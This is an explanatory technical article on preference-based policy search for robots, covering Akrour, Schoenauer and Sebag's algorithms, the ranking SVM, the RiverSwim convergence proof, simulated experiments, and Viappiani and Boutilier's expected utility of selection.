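# Preference-based policy search with active ranking of robot behaviours: from preference-based policy learning to programming by feedback

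## Training a robot without a reward function

Preference-based policy search teaches a robot by comparison. The robot tries a behaviour, a person says whether it was better or worse than an earlier one, and a program uses the answers to estimate what the person wants and to choose the behaviour the robot should try next. The ranking is called "active" because the program selects which behaviours to compare. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its actions through trial and feedback, but it does not use the numerical score that reinforcement learning usually requires.

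Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, of the TAO research group at Université Paris-Sud and the French institutes INRIA and CNRS, developed one line of this work between 2011 and 2014. Their first algorithm, preference-based policy learning, appeared in 2011. APRIL (2012) added a way to actively choose which robot behaviours to show the person, and a Bayesian version (2013) added a model of the person's mistakes. In 2014 they presented the whole approach as a new way of writing programs, which they called "programming by feedback".

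### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Here it is usually a vector of parameters, such as the weights of a small neural network that maps sensor values to motor commands. A trajectory is the record of the states the robot passes through and the actions it takes when it runs a policy for a fixed number of time steps. A demonstration is a run that the robot performs for someone to judge, though elsewhere in robotics the word usually means a person showing the robot what to do. The person who judges is called the expert, but they may have no idea how to solve the task and only need to recognise progress.

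Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number r(s) for each state s. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, write it in the standard way:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s₀, s₁, … are the successive states, and E is an average over everything that varies by chance, such as the starting state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward fifty steps away counts about 8% as much as an immediate one.

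Many algorithms find a high-return policy using a value function, which gives the return the robot can expect from each state onwards. They estimate the values, change the policy so that it leads to better states, and estimate again. This process is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the robot visits its states and actions infinitely often and the state description contains everything relevant about the robot's past. Cheap robots rarely have such a description. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) uses infra-red sensors that reach 6 cm, so the robot cannot distinguish between places far from a wall.

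Direct policy search looks for the policy parameters θ that maximize the return J(θ), without estimating the value of each state. If J has a known formula, the search can follow its gradient. If J has no known formula but can be computed, like the score of a Tetris-playing program, the search can draw many parameter vectors at random, keep the best and draw more near them. If J can be neither written down nor computed, the learner has to estimate it from evidence before searching. Preference-based policy search handles this last case by estimating J from comparisons.

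### Why a swarm has no reward to hand out

The work grew out of Symbrion, a European swarm robotics project that ran from February 2008 to January 2013 and funded Akrour. University of York (2008) described the project's robots as slightly larger than a sugar cube and mentioned rescue after earthquakes as a possible use. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the plan was for robots in very large swarms to dock with each other, share energy and computing power, and act as one organism in places too dangerous or uncertain for people. The *SYMBRION* page of LRI, the laboratory in Paris, lists Schoenauer as responsible for the lab's share of the project.

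The person in charge of a swarm knows what the swarm should achieve, but not what each robot should do at a given moment so that a thousand of them together achieve it. In the 2011 paper, Akrour and colleagues call this an inverse problem and compare it to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony completes its task. Nobody can write a reward for the individual robot, because the goal is defined only for the group. A person also can't demonstrate the right behaviour by controlling one robot, because that behaviour is unknown, and a person could hardly play the part of a swarm robot even if it were known.

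Robots are often trained in a simulator to avoid such problems, but the 2011 paper gives two reasons why this works badly for swarms. The computation needed for simulation grows faster than the number of robots. Cheap robots also differ from one another because of manufacturing tolerances, so physical runs vary a great deal and a simulation of the standard robot predicts them poorly. Without a simulator, however, the learner has only the robot's own log of sensor and motor values, and lacks facts that a simulator would supply, such as the distance from the robot to an obstacle or to its neighbours.

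A person who watches two runs can still say which one was closer to the mark, and the whole approach rests on that ability.

It is less clear how far the swarm case supports the approach. The 2011 experiments, all run in a simulator for reproducibility, involved one robot in a maze and then two robots exploring an arena together. In the two-robot task, a formula stood in for the expert by counting the patches of floor explored while the robots stayed near each other. Someone could therefore write a score for that task, at least for the pair, although it required both robots' positions, which neither could read from its own sensors. The experiments test whether a learner can recover a hidden score from comparisons, but the claim that no one could write a score for swarm tasks is supported only by argument.

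### What each kind of teaching asks of the teacher

The case for comparisons also applies outside swarm robotics. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) orders the ways of teaching a robot by how much expertise they require, from writing a reward function, which requires the most, to ranking two demonstrations, which requires the least.

Writing a reward function demands the most of a person, who must attach a number to any state the robot might reach. Sometimes the task has a natural measure, such as passengers' waiting time for a program that controls lifts or distance covered for a robot that learns to walk, but often it has none. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a medical treatment study that scored a patient's death at −60. The number should clearly be very negative, but there is no medical reason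 to choose −60 over −600, and the only practical way to find out how the choice affects the resulting treatment is trial and error. In robot football, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much.

A robot must also be able to learn from its reward. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure, where the only reward is on the treasure itself. This reward is correct, but the robot gets no feedback until it finds the treasure by luck. The designer therefore has to describe the goal and also provide feedback along the way. Reward design was still a concern when Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) opened *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* with the dependence of reinforcement learning on accurately engineered rewards.

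Showing a solution spares the person the numbers. The best-known method of this type is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes a good trajectory from a person and looks for a reward that would explain it. It starts from a list of features of each state, φ(s), for instance the speed of a car or whether it has left the road, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s). The score of a whole trajectory is then a weighted sum as well:

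J(u) = Σₕ γʰ w·φ(sₕ) = w·μ(u), with μ(u) = Σₕ γʰ φ(sₕ)

Here h counts the time steps of a trajectory u, so μ(u) is the total amount of each feature in the trajectory. The algorithm computes the best policy for its current w, then adjusts w so that the person's trajectory scores higher than every policy found so far by a clear margin, and repeats. The margin is needed because a constant reward would otherwise fit any behaviour.

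Preference-based policy search uses the weighted sum from inverse reinforcement learning but drops most of the rest. Akrour and colleagues explained in 2012 that inverse reinforcement learning starts from a trajectory that is supposed to be optimal, solves a full reinforcement learning problem in each round using a model of the world, and depends on well-chosen features. The starting trajectory is the weak point whenever people and robots have different bodies, because a person's trajectory may be far from optimal for the robot or physically impossible for it. A trajectory that the robot itself produced is at least feasible.

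Correcting the robot requires somewhat less of the person. In coactive policy learning, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2013, the robot proposes trajectories and the person re-ranks them or directly improves one. The correction must be an improvement but need not be a perfect solution, so the person must know which changes would make the behaviour better. Because the person does the exploring, the robot is less likely to get stuck with a mediocre behaviour that no small change improves.

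Comparing two demonstrations requires the least expertise, because the expert doesn't need to know or show how to do better. She must still watch the demonstrations and remember the good ones, and the 2014 paper acknowledges that its predecessors assumed dedicated people who would take that time and judge reliably.

The learner has to find by itself what the teacher no longer supplies. An answer of "better" or "worse" carries at most one bit of information, so twenty answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. A neural network's weights have far more possible settings than that. With so little information, a learner can hope to succeed only if it describes behaviour compactly and chooses its questions well. Most of the technical work between 2011 and 2014 went into those two problems.

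The expert compares behaviours instead of scoring them, but the method still relies on a score. Akrour and colleagues assume throughout that the expert's answers reflect a hidden score and that this score is a weighted sum, so any two trajectories can be compared. Fürnkranz and colleagues make a weaker assumption and allow two trajectories to be incomparable, as when one is better for one goal and worse for another. This makes it harder even to decide which of two policies is better, because there is no average score to compare.

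### The loop, and two ways it can fail

All the algorithms from 2011 to 2014 repeat the same cycle:

1. *Demonstrate.* The robot runs a policy in front of the expert.
2. *Compare.* The expert says how the new demonstration ranks against earlier ones, in the later versions usually against the best so far. The demonstration and the answer go into an archive.
3. *Fit.* The learner looks for weights w that agree with the archive. The weighted sum of w and u, where u is now a vector that describes a trajectory, is its utility estimate, a learned substitute for the missing return.
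4. *Choose.* The learner searches for a new policy to show. In 2011 it favoured a high utility estimate plus a bonus for being different from everything in the archive; from 2012 it used expected utility of selection, a criterion that weighs how much the expert's next choice would be worth.

In 2013, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ran the cycle with a person and a real robot on a simplified version of the Symbrion docking problem (*On-board Robot Interactive Training*). A small wheeled robot called an e-puck had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on. The e-puck ran a policy for 80 time steps. The person then rated the policy without entering a number, by triggering the e-puck's front sensors for "better than the best so far", its back sensors for "worse" or its side sensors for "neither", and put it back at the start.

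The expert in this cycle ranks policies by ranking whole trajectories. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) instead learn to rank the actions available to the robot in a given state. Their paper was presented at the same conference as the first of the Paris papers.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag state in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013) that the method is useful only if it can learn from roughly a few dozen judgments and tolerate errors in them.

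The target for the first condition has fallen over time. The 2011 paper aimed at a few dozen to a couple of hundred comparisons, the 2012 paper reported a couple of dozen, and the 2014 paper claims a handful. The tasks also changed, so the falling numbers do not by themselves prove that the learner improved. It also matters who made the comparisons. In the 2011 experiments and some of the later ones, it was a simulated expert, a program that compares demonstrations by a hidden score. Unlike a person, such a program does not get bored, and it makes mistakes only if it is programmed to.

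In one of the five e-puck runs, the person mistakenly preferred a trajectory that had spent clearly less time at the goal. This misled the learner, but it recovered one round later. The recovery is encouraging, though it followed a single mistake on an easy task.

Akrour and colleagues expect the expert to make most of her errors near the start and end of a session. At the start, all the demonstrations are so bad that she has no real basis for preferring one to another. Near the end, they are all good and differ only slightly, so she can easily rank them in the wrong order. Long demonstrations make errors more likely because she has more to watch and remember. Errors can also lead to more errors, since poor answers cause the learner to show less relevant behaviour, which discourages the expert and makes her answer more carelessly.

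The two conditions also conflict. A learner that works from twenty answers has to rely heavily on each one, and it has few others with which to correct a false one. If it gives each answer less weight to guard against errors, it will need more answers.

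## 2011: Preference-based policy learning

Akrour and colleagues' 2011 algorithm builds the compact description of behaviour from the robot's log. It fits a score to the expert's rankings and uses that score to choose which policy to show her next. She ranks each new demonstration against all the earlier ones.

### From the robot's log to sensorimotor states

At every time step, the robot records the values of its sensors and motors. The robot in the 2011 experiments has eight infra-red sensors and two motors, so it records a list of ten numbers at each step, and a run of 2,000 steps produces 2,000 lists. Almost no two lists are identical, so the learner first has to group similar ones.

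The learner builds a set of sensorimotor states with ε-clustering, which goes through the log one entry at a time. Each state is an earlier log entry used as a reference point. When a new entry x arrives, the learner measures its distance to every state in the set, where distance is the largest difference in any single sensor or motor value. It adds x as a new state only if the nearest existing state is more than ε away. The learner uses only the ten numbers in each state, so nobody has to say what a state means, although a person might recognise one as "wall close on the left, turning right".

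The behavioural representation u of a trajectory has one coordinate for each state sᵢ, equal to the share of the H time steps that the robot spent near it:

u[i] = (number of steps h with ‖xₕ − sᵢ‖∞ < ε) / H

Suppose a robot has a single sensor that reads between 0 and 1, ε is 0.45, and the log is 0.0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7. The first reading becomes state 1, and the second is close enough to count towards it. The third is 0.6 away from state 1, so it becomes state 2, and the fourth is close to state 2. State 1 gets a share of 2/4 and state 2 gets 3/4, because the reading 0.3 is within 0.45 of both. Under this formula, the shares can add up to more than one. In their 2012 paper, Akrour and colleagues treat the shares as adding up to exactly one, which would be true if each reading counted towards only one state.

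The robot discovers new states as it tries new policies, so u grows longer during training. Old descriptions remain usable because the learner gives earlier trajectories a zero for every state discovered later.

This representation requires no knowledge of the task, unlike the hand-picked features of inverse reinforcement learning. But as ε shrinks, the number of states can grow like (1/ε) to the power b′, where b′ is the number of independent ways in which the readings vary. If b′ were 5, halving ε would multiply the number of states by 32. The expert has some control over this growth because she sets ε, and at ε = 0.45 the learner found fewer than 1,000 states in the robot experiments. Akrour and colleagues still call the growth the main limitation of their approach, and propose to vary the fineness of the states adaptively instead of using one ε everywhere.

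The description also depends on where the robot starts, though dropping the first part of each run from the log reduces this effect. A more basic problem is that the description omits the order of events. A robot that follows a wall and then crosses open floor gets the same u as one that does these things in the opposite order. If the expert cares about the order, no choice of w can express her preference.

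### Why the learner scores behaviour instead of network weights

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues tried to learn the score directly from the 121 weights of the policy's neural network instead of from the log, but this produced very little learning. Using the weights would seem simpler because they already describe the policy numerically.

Their explanation in the 2012 paper is that the expert judges only the robot's behaviour, which a tiny change in the network can change completely. Two nearly identical networks may steer the robot differently in front of an obstacle, one slightly left and the other slightly right. A few hundred steps later the two robots are in different parts of the arena, and the expert may strongly prefer one run to the other.

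Scoring a policy by a weighted sum of its network weights makes the problem worse. If the score were w·θ, with θ the vector of network weights, raising a given network weight would always help or always hurt, whatever the other 120 were. In a neural network, the effect of one weight depends on the others. Swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections changes θ but not the robot's behaviour, so the same behaviour would generally get two different scores.

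A weighted sum is much better suited to the shares of time a robot spends in different situations. It is at least plausible that more time bumping along a wall is worse, that more time near the other robot is better, and that a few dozen rankings are enough to learn both.

The learner still needs the network because it can't work backwards from a desirable u to a θ that produces it. It has to choose a θ, run the robot and observe the resulting u. So the method keeps both descriptions, a choice Akrour and colleagues defended again in 2013. They argued that competent policies need a large parameter space, while a moderate number of preferences is only enough to learn a score on a simpler description.

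### Fitting the score with a ranking support vector machine

Suppose the archive holds t demonstrations, numbered from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₜ. The learner finds w by solving a standard problem from the field of learning to rank, known as a ranking support vector machine:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w·uᵢ − w·uⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair with i > j

Each pair of demonstrations has one constraint, which requires the better demonstration to score at least 1 more than the worse one. The slack variable ξᵢⱼ measures how far the pair falls short of that margin. The constant C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized, and the 2011 experiments used the software's default of 1.

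Ranking t demonstrations gives t(t−1)/2 pairwise constraints, so 3 demonstrations give 3 constraints and 39 give 741. Placing a new demonstration in the whole ranking therefore gives the learner more information than a single "better" or "worse" judgement would.

Many different w usually satisfy the constraints, and the term ½‖w‖² selects the smallest. Because the required gap is 1 whatever the length of w, the smallest w also separates the demonstrations by the largest gap relative to its length. If no demonstration has visited a state, that state's weight has no effect on any constraint, so the smallest w sets it to zero. A trajectory therefore gets no credit for reaching new states, which causes problems later.

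The slack variables are this version's only protection against an expert who answers inconsistently. When her rankings don't fit any weighted sum, the learner can violate a few of them, at a penalty, instead of having to satisfy them all. This protection is fairly crude because the required gap is 1 for every pair, even though she is far more likely to make a mistake when she barely sees a difference than when the choice is obvious. The 2011 experiments don't show how well it works, because their simulated experts never ranked the worse run higher.

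The fitted score depends only on the log, so the robot can compute it on board and rate its own behaviour without human input. Because the score doesn't refer to the network, it could in principle also be used on a robot with the same sensors and motors but a different kind of controller.

Each weight w[i] indicates whether visiting the corresponding sensorimotor state has distinguished the better demonstrations from the worse ones so far. It can rise and fall during training, unlike the value of a state in ordinary reinforcement learning, which only rises as the robot discovers better policies. Early in training, a robot that moves along a wall at all may be preferred to one that spins on the spot, so the wall states get a high weight. Once the robot moves along walls in every demonstration, those states no longer separate good demonstrations from bad ones, and their weight may fall again.

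### Searching for the next policy

The learner now looks for a policy with a high score. It can't follow the gradient of the score, because the score is a function of u and the search takes place in θ. Akrour and colleagues therefore use a (1+λ) evolution strategy, which only needs to compare candidates. It keeps the best parameter vector found so far, draws λ new ones from a Gaussian distribution around it, and moves to the best of them if that one scores higher.

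In the experiments, λ is 7 and the variance of the Gaussian starts at 0.3. Each round that brings an improvement multiplies the variance by 1.5, and each round without one multiplies it by 1.5 to the power −1/4, or about 0.9, so the variance stays level when one round in five succeeds. The learner goes through 10 rounds before each demonstration to the expert in the maze, and 5 in the two-robot task. The robot has to run every candidate to obtain its u, so each demonstration in the maze requires 70 runs, which the number of rankings does not include.

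If the learner searched for the highest utility estimate alone, it would keep returning to what it has already seen, since anything new has weight zero. So the candidates compete on a sum of two terms:

F(u) = w·u + α · E(u)

The second term is a diversity bonus. To compute it, the learner compares the set of states that the candidate visited with the set visited in each archived demonstration. Let a be the number of states that only the candidate visited, b the number that only the archived demonstration visited, and c the number they share. Their difference is

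Δ = (a + b − c) / ( √(a+c) · √(b+c) )

and E(u) is the smallest Δ over the whole archive, so a candidate earns a high bonus only if it differs from every demonstration so far. If the two sets are identical, Δ is −1. If each contains ten states and they share five, it is 0.5, and if they share none it is 2. Time plays no role here: a state that the robot brushed for a single step counts as much as one where it spent half the run.

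The factor α sets the weight of the bonus and changes after every demonstration. If the new demonstration beats everything in the archive, the learner multiplies α by a constant c greater than 1 (unrelated to the c in Δ). If not, the learner divides α by the p-th root of that constant, so that p failures cancel one success. Akrour and colleagues took the idea from the way evolution strategies adjust their step size, where a run of successes suggests that the search can take larger steps.

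A learner that is stuck on a mediocre behaviour keeps failing, so α keeps shrinking and the learner explores less just when it needs something new. But each failed demonstration also goes into the archive and corrects w, which partly justifies relying more on w after failures. The rule for updating α has no derivation, and its inventors called it a heuristic and replaced it in their 2012 paper.

### The first two demonstrations

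Learning cannot begin until the expert has ranked some behaviours, but a robot controlled by a network with random weights usually does nothing worth ranking. It may spin on the spot or drive into a wall and stay there, and two such runs give her no basis for a preference.

The learner generates a set of random policies and chooses two to show the expert. The first is the one with the highest entropy, −Σ u[i] log u[i]. The entropy is zero if the robot spends the whole run in one sensorimotor state, and it grows as the robot divides its time evenly among more states. The second is the policy whose Δ from the first is greatest. The expert should find it easier to say which of these she prefers than if she were shown the first two policies generated, and her answer should involve many states at once.

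This is only useful where the robot's sensors have something to detect. In an empty arena the robot can visit only one state, so every policy has an entropy of zero.

### RiverSwim: a worked example and a proof

Akrour and colleagues prove that the algorithm works for one artificial problem, RiverSwim. The problem is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows why the algorithm includes the diversity bonus.

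The robot starts at the left end of a row of N states and should reach the right end. A policy assigns one action, left or right, to each state. The robot moves right until it reaches the first state assigned left, and never gets past it. With six states, the 2⁶ = 64 policies therefore produce only six behaviours. Half of the policies assign left to the first state, so they never move the robot out of it, and only two take the robot to state 6. The expert prefers whichever policy takes the robot further.

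For the proof, u contains a 1 for every state that the robot visits and a 0 for every other state, in place of time shares. Suppose the expert has seen three policies, which reached states 2, 4 and 5:

- reaching state 2: u = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- reaching state 4: u = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- reaching state 5: u = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0)

The second must score at least 1 more than the first. They differ only in states 3 and 4, so w₃ + w₄ ≥ 1. The third must score at least 1 more than the second, so w₅ ≥ 1. The constraint between the first and the third follows from these two. The smallest w splits the required 1 evenly between states 3 and 4, because ¼ + ¼ is less than 1² + 0², and it puts zero everywhere else:

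w = (0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 0)

The three policies score 0, 1 and 2. A policy that reaches state 6 also scores 2, because state 6 has weight zero. That policy would solve the task, but its estimated utility is no higher than that of a policy the expert has already seen.

The weights add up to t − 1, which is 2 here, because each of the t − 1 gaps between neighbouring demonstrations contributes 1. Akrour and colleagues print the sum as t, but their constraints give t − 1. The slip doesn't affect the proof, which depends only on how the scores compare with each other.

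Adding the bonus breaks the tie. Any policy whose behaviour is already in the archive has E = −1, while the policy that reaches state 6 shares five states with its nearest neighbour and adds one, so its bonus is (1 − 5)/√30, or about −0.73. The full comparison depends on α:

| Furthest state reached | Already shown? | Utility estimate | E | Total with α = 1 | Total with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
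| 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | no | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.08 | −1.23 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | yes | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | no | 2 | −0.73 | 1.27 | −0.19 |

With α = 1, the learner picks the policy that reaches state 6 and solves the task. With α = 3, it picks the policy that stays in state 1, a useless but unfamiliar behaviour. The choice switches at an α of about 2.7.

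The first of the convergence proof's two steps concerns generating an improvement. In RiverSwim, the search takes the best policy so far and flips each of its N actions with probability 1/N. To get further, it must flip the action in the state where the robot now turns back and keep the actions in all earlier states. The probability of this is at least (1/N)·(1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is greater than 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. With six states and a best policy that reaches state 5, the exact probability is 8.0% and the bound is 6.1%. The search therefore needs at most eN candidates on average to find an improvement, and since there are at most N − 1 improvements to make, it needs fewer than eN² in all. The robot tries out all these candidate policies, but the expert never sees most of them.

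The second step is to show that the learner recognises an improved policy. A policy that gets further than all the others has the same utility estimate as the best so far and a higher bonus, so it beats everything in the archive. It must also beat new but worse policies, such as the one that stops at state 3. Each of those misses at least one state with a positive weight, and every positive weight is greater than 1/N, so its utility estimate is lower by more than 1/N. Its bonus may be higher, but only by a limited amount, so the difference in utility outweighs the difference in bonus if α is sufficiently small.

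The proof assumes that condition instead of deriving it. The rule for α increases it after every success and doesn't keep it below 2.7 or any other limit. This does little harm in the example. If the learner shows the policy that stays in state 1, that policy enters the archive, its bonus drops to −1, and the policy that reaches state 6 ranks first in the next round. So a large α would probably waste some demonstrations without permanently stopping the learner, but the proof doesn't count those demonstrations.

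The result's implications for robots are less clear. In RiverSwim, the behaviours form a single line from worst to best, the expert's preference follows that line without error, and flipping one action always leads to the next improvement. A maze shares only the error-free expert, because the experimenters programmed her that way. The proof also covers yes-or-no visits and flipped actions, while the robots use time shares and Gaussian changes to network weights. The proof is best read as a check that the parts of the algorithm work together.

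### The experiments and their baselines

The evidence for harder problems comes from three simulated tasks. The robot tasks ran in Roborobo, which Bredeche began in 2009 for the Symbrion project. *Roborobo! a Fast Robot Simulator for Swarm and Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Weel and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a compromise between slow, realistic robot simulators and fast, unrealistic ones. It models robots such as the e-puck in two dimensions and can run up to 6,000 of them on a laptop with 4 GB of memory. That makes it practical to repeat each experiment many times, and every 2011 result is an average over 41 runs. However, results from a light two-dimensional model give little evidence of how the method would cope with cheap robots that differ from one another, and those differences were one of the reasons for avoiding simulators.

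The robot's network takes the eight infra-red readings and a constant as input, has ten hidden neurons, and outputs the two motor commands. The arena measures 6.4 square metres.

Akrour and colleagues compared the algorithm with four alternatives, using a simulated expert to rank the demonstrations in every task. "Expert-only" has no learned score and sends its candidates straight to the expert, so comparing it with the algorithm shows how much the learned score helps. Novelty search ignores the expert's preferences and always shows the candidate that differs most from its nearest neighbours in the archive. The other two each change one part of the algorithm. One learns the score on network weights, and the other starts from ordinary random policies.

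#### The grid world

The first task is a two-dimensional RiverSwim. The robot starts in the lower left corner of a 4 × 4 grid, and should reach the upper right corner and stay there. It makes 16 moves, each in one of four directions. The 4¹⁶ possible sequences, more than four billion, produce only 6,334 different time-share descriptions. The learner can compare them all and pick the one with the highest total, so it needs no evolution strategy here.

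Novelty search found an optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, and preference-based policy learning found one at about the 30th. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to the problem being small enough for exploration alone to succeed. The exploration bonus was also very important to their own algorithm.

Over the first 100 demonstrations, novelty search found two optimal policies on average, and preference-based policy learning found about 25. Novelty search isn't rewarded for returning to a goal it has already reached, while preference-based policy learning can use its learned score of what the expert likes to produce more good policies. For finding a single good policy, though, novelty search was more efficient on this task.

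#### The maze

The second task is much harder. The robot has to cross a maze to a green zone on the far side within 2,000 time steps, and a controller that took the right route would need about 1,000. The simulated expert prefers the run that gets closer to the zone or, if both reach it, the one that gets there sooner. Two runs count as tied if they differ by less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps.

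The robot has no sensor for the green zone, and its sensor readings are the same everywhere far from a wall. The learner therefore can't identify a "goal" state and give it a high weight. It can only favour patterns of sensing and moving that tend to occur as the robot gets closer to the zone.

The robot reached the zone after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for expert-only. Akrour and colleagues report a gain of about threefold, although the ratio is closer to 3.6. They attribute it to the learned score, which filters out most of the poor candidates before the expert sees them. Novelty search did worse than even expert-only, so its success in the small grid didn't carry over to a space where behaviours can differ in many more ways.

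The figure of 39 is the 2011 paper's best support for the claim that a few dozen answers are enough. However, a program gave these answers, and each one placed a new run within the whole ranking.

#### Two robots

In the third task, two robots start at random positions and run the same policy. The simulated expert counts the floor tiles, each 25 units square, that either robot explores while the two are less than 100 units apart. Most policies score almost nothing because the robots wander apart. A robot's sensors can also barely distinguish its partner from an obstacle.

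Preference-based policy learning needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as the expert-only approach. Novelty search again came last, slightly but significantly behind expert-only. The larger gain is consistent with the role of filtering, which spares the expert more viewing when more candidates are worthless. However, two robot tasks are too few to conclude that the advantage grows with difficulty.

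#### Which parts of the algorithm mattered

Akrour and colleagues also used the maze to test the behavioural representation. To isolate its effect, they switched off the diversity bonus and compared a score learned on time shares with one learned on the 121 network weights. The version using weights learned very little. In the full comparison it was no faster than expert-only, so fitting a score to the expert's rankings had not helped. This is the paper's clearest result, since the two versions received the same kind of answers and differed only in the score's inputs.

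The special choice of the first two policies mattered far less. In the maze, a learner that began with ordinary random policies caught up after the first few steps. In the two-robot task it also caught up quickly and may have been slightly ahead by the end of training.

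## Expected utility of selection: choosing which options to show

The diversity bonus that Akrour and colleagues used in 2011 had no theory behind its size. The criterion that replaced it a year later came from Viappiani and Boutilier's *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010), a paper on recommender systems, which suggest products to customers. A customer choosing between two laptops is in much the same position as an expert choosing between two robot runs.

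### An earlier case: searching for an image

Computer graphics artists often know how a surface should look, but not which rendering settings will produce that look. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes a program that shows the artist two images, asks which she prefers, and uses the answer to choose the next pair. The program models her preferences with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each combination of settings a predicted value and an estimate of that prediction's uncertainty.

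The program then looks for the settings with the greatest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which an image would beat the highest value predicted so far, counting any worse image as zero. An image can score well because its predicted value is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. A common alternative was to show the image with the most uncertain prediction, which helps the program learn the artist's taste across all settings, including those she would never choose.

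Brochu and colleagues compared expected improvement with maximum uncertainty by asking five people to find a target image among 38 materials, clicking each time on whichever of two images looked more like it. One of the two was always the image with the highest predicted value, and the method under test chose the other. Over 50 trials per method, expected improvement took 8.56 clicks on average and maximum uncertainty took 17.87. Maximum uncertainty was hardly better than scattering images at random over the space of settings, which took 18.40.

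The participants could see the target, which made the task easier than real design work, and there were few settings to search. In separate tests with simulated answers, expected improvement did well with two or four settings, but with six, neither method came reliably close to the best value within 50 questions. By comparison, the 2011 robot's neural network has 121 weights.

### What a pair of options is worth

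Viappiani and Boutilier begin with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the weight vectors w that the person might have. They update it by Bayes' rule after each choice she makes. If she never errs, the update removes every w under which she would have chosen differently and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

The expected utility of a single option x is its average utility under the belief:

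EU(x) = E[ w·x ]

Suppose a robot divides its time between two sensorimotor states, and the expert cares about the time spent in only one of them. The learner doesn't know which, so w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) each have probability ½. The expert has seen one demonstration, u* = (0.6, 0.4), which is therefore the best so far. The robot can also produce three other behaviours:

- a = (0.9, 0.1)
- b = (0.5, 0.5)
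- c = (0.1, 0.9)

The expected utility of u* is ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.5. The other three also have an expected utility of 0.5, so the learner can't use expected utility to choose which of the four to show.

The behaviours do differ in what they offer as part of a pair, because the expert can take whichever of the two suits her. The expected utility of selection (EUS) is the average utility of the option she would pick. If she never errs, that is

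EUS({x, y}) = E[ max(w·x, w·y) ]

With the pair {c, u*}, an expert who values the first state picks u* and gets 0.6, while one who values the second picks c and gets 0.9. The EUS is the average of the two, 0.75.

The pair is also a question, and the answer may point to an option that is better than either of the two shown. The expected posterior utility (EPU) measures this. It is the average utility of the best option available anywhere, once the learner knows the answer:

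EPU({x, y}) = P(x chosen) · maxᵥ EU(v | x chosen) + P(y chosen) · maxᵥ EU(v | y chosen)

Here v ranges over all available options, and EU(v | x chosen) is the expected utility of v under the updated belief. If the expert picks u* over c, w must be (1, 0), and the learner can offer her a, which is worth 0.9. If she picks c, no option is better than c, which is also worth 0.9. The EPU of {c, u*} is therefore 0.9. Before the question, the learner could do no better than 0.5, so the answer adds 0.4 on average, which is the expected value of information.

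| Pair shown | She values the first state | She values the second state | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {b, u*} | picks u*, 0.6 | picks b, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| {a, u*} | picks a, 0.9 | picks u*, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| {c, u*} | picks u*, 0.6 | picks c, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| {a, c} | picks a, 0.9 | picks c, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All four pairs have the same EPU because the expert's choice from any pair reveals which state she values. Their EUS varies widely because {b, u*} offers her two middling behaviours, while {a, c} includes an excellent one whichever state she values.

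Showing the two options with the highest expected utility can be a poor choice. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (2020), the journal version of Viappiani and Boutilier's work, gives an example with laptops. Half the customers care only about processor speed and half only about battery life. The two laptops that compromise between these features have the highest expected utility, but their EUS as a pair is only 0.6. The fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life together have an EUS of 1.0.

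### The best pair to show is also the best question

In the table, {a, c} has the highest EUS, and no pair has a higher EPU. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that when answers contain no errors, a pair with the highest EUS always has the highest EPU too, and the two values are equal. The proof takes three steps.

1. *No pair's EUS exceeds its own EPU.* The option she picks is still available after her answer, so the best available option is worth at least as much on average.
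2. *For every pair {x, y}, some pair has an EUS at least as high as the EPU of {x, y}.* Let x′ be the best option available once she has picked x, and y′ the best once she has picked y. In the EPU of {x, y}, each weight vector w contributes w·x′ if she would pick x and w·y′ if she would pick y. In the EUS of {x′, y′}, the same w contributes whichever of w·x′ and w·y′ is larger. No weight vector contributes less to the second average than to the first.
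3. *The two maxima are equal.* Applying step 2 to the pair with the highest EPU shows that the highest EUS is at least as large. By step 1, it can't be larger.

The pair with the highest EUS is therefore also an optimal question, because its EPU can't be lower than its EUS. The argument still works if x′ and y′ are the same option, since adding any second option to that option cannot reduce the EUS.

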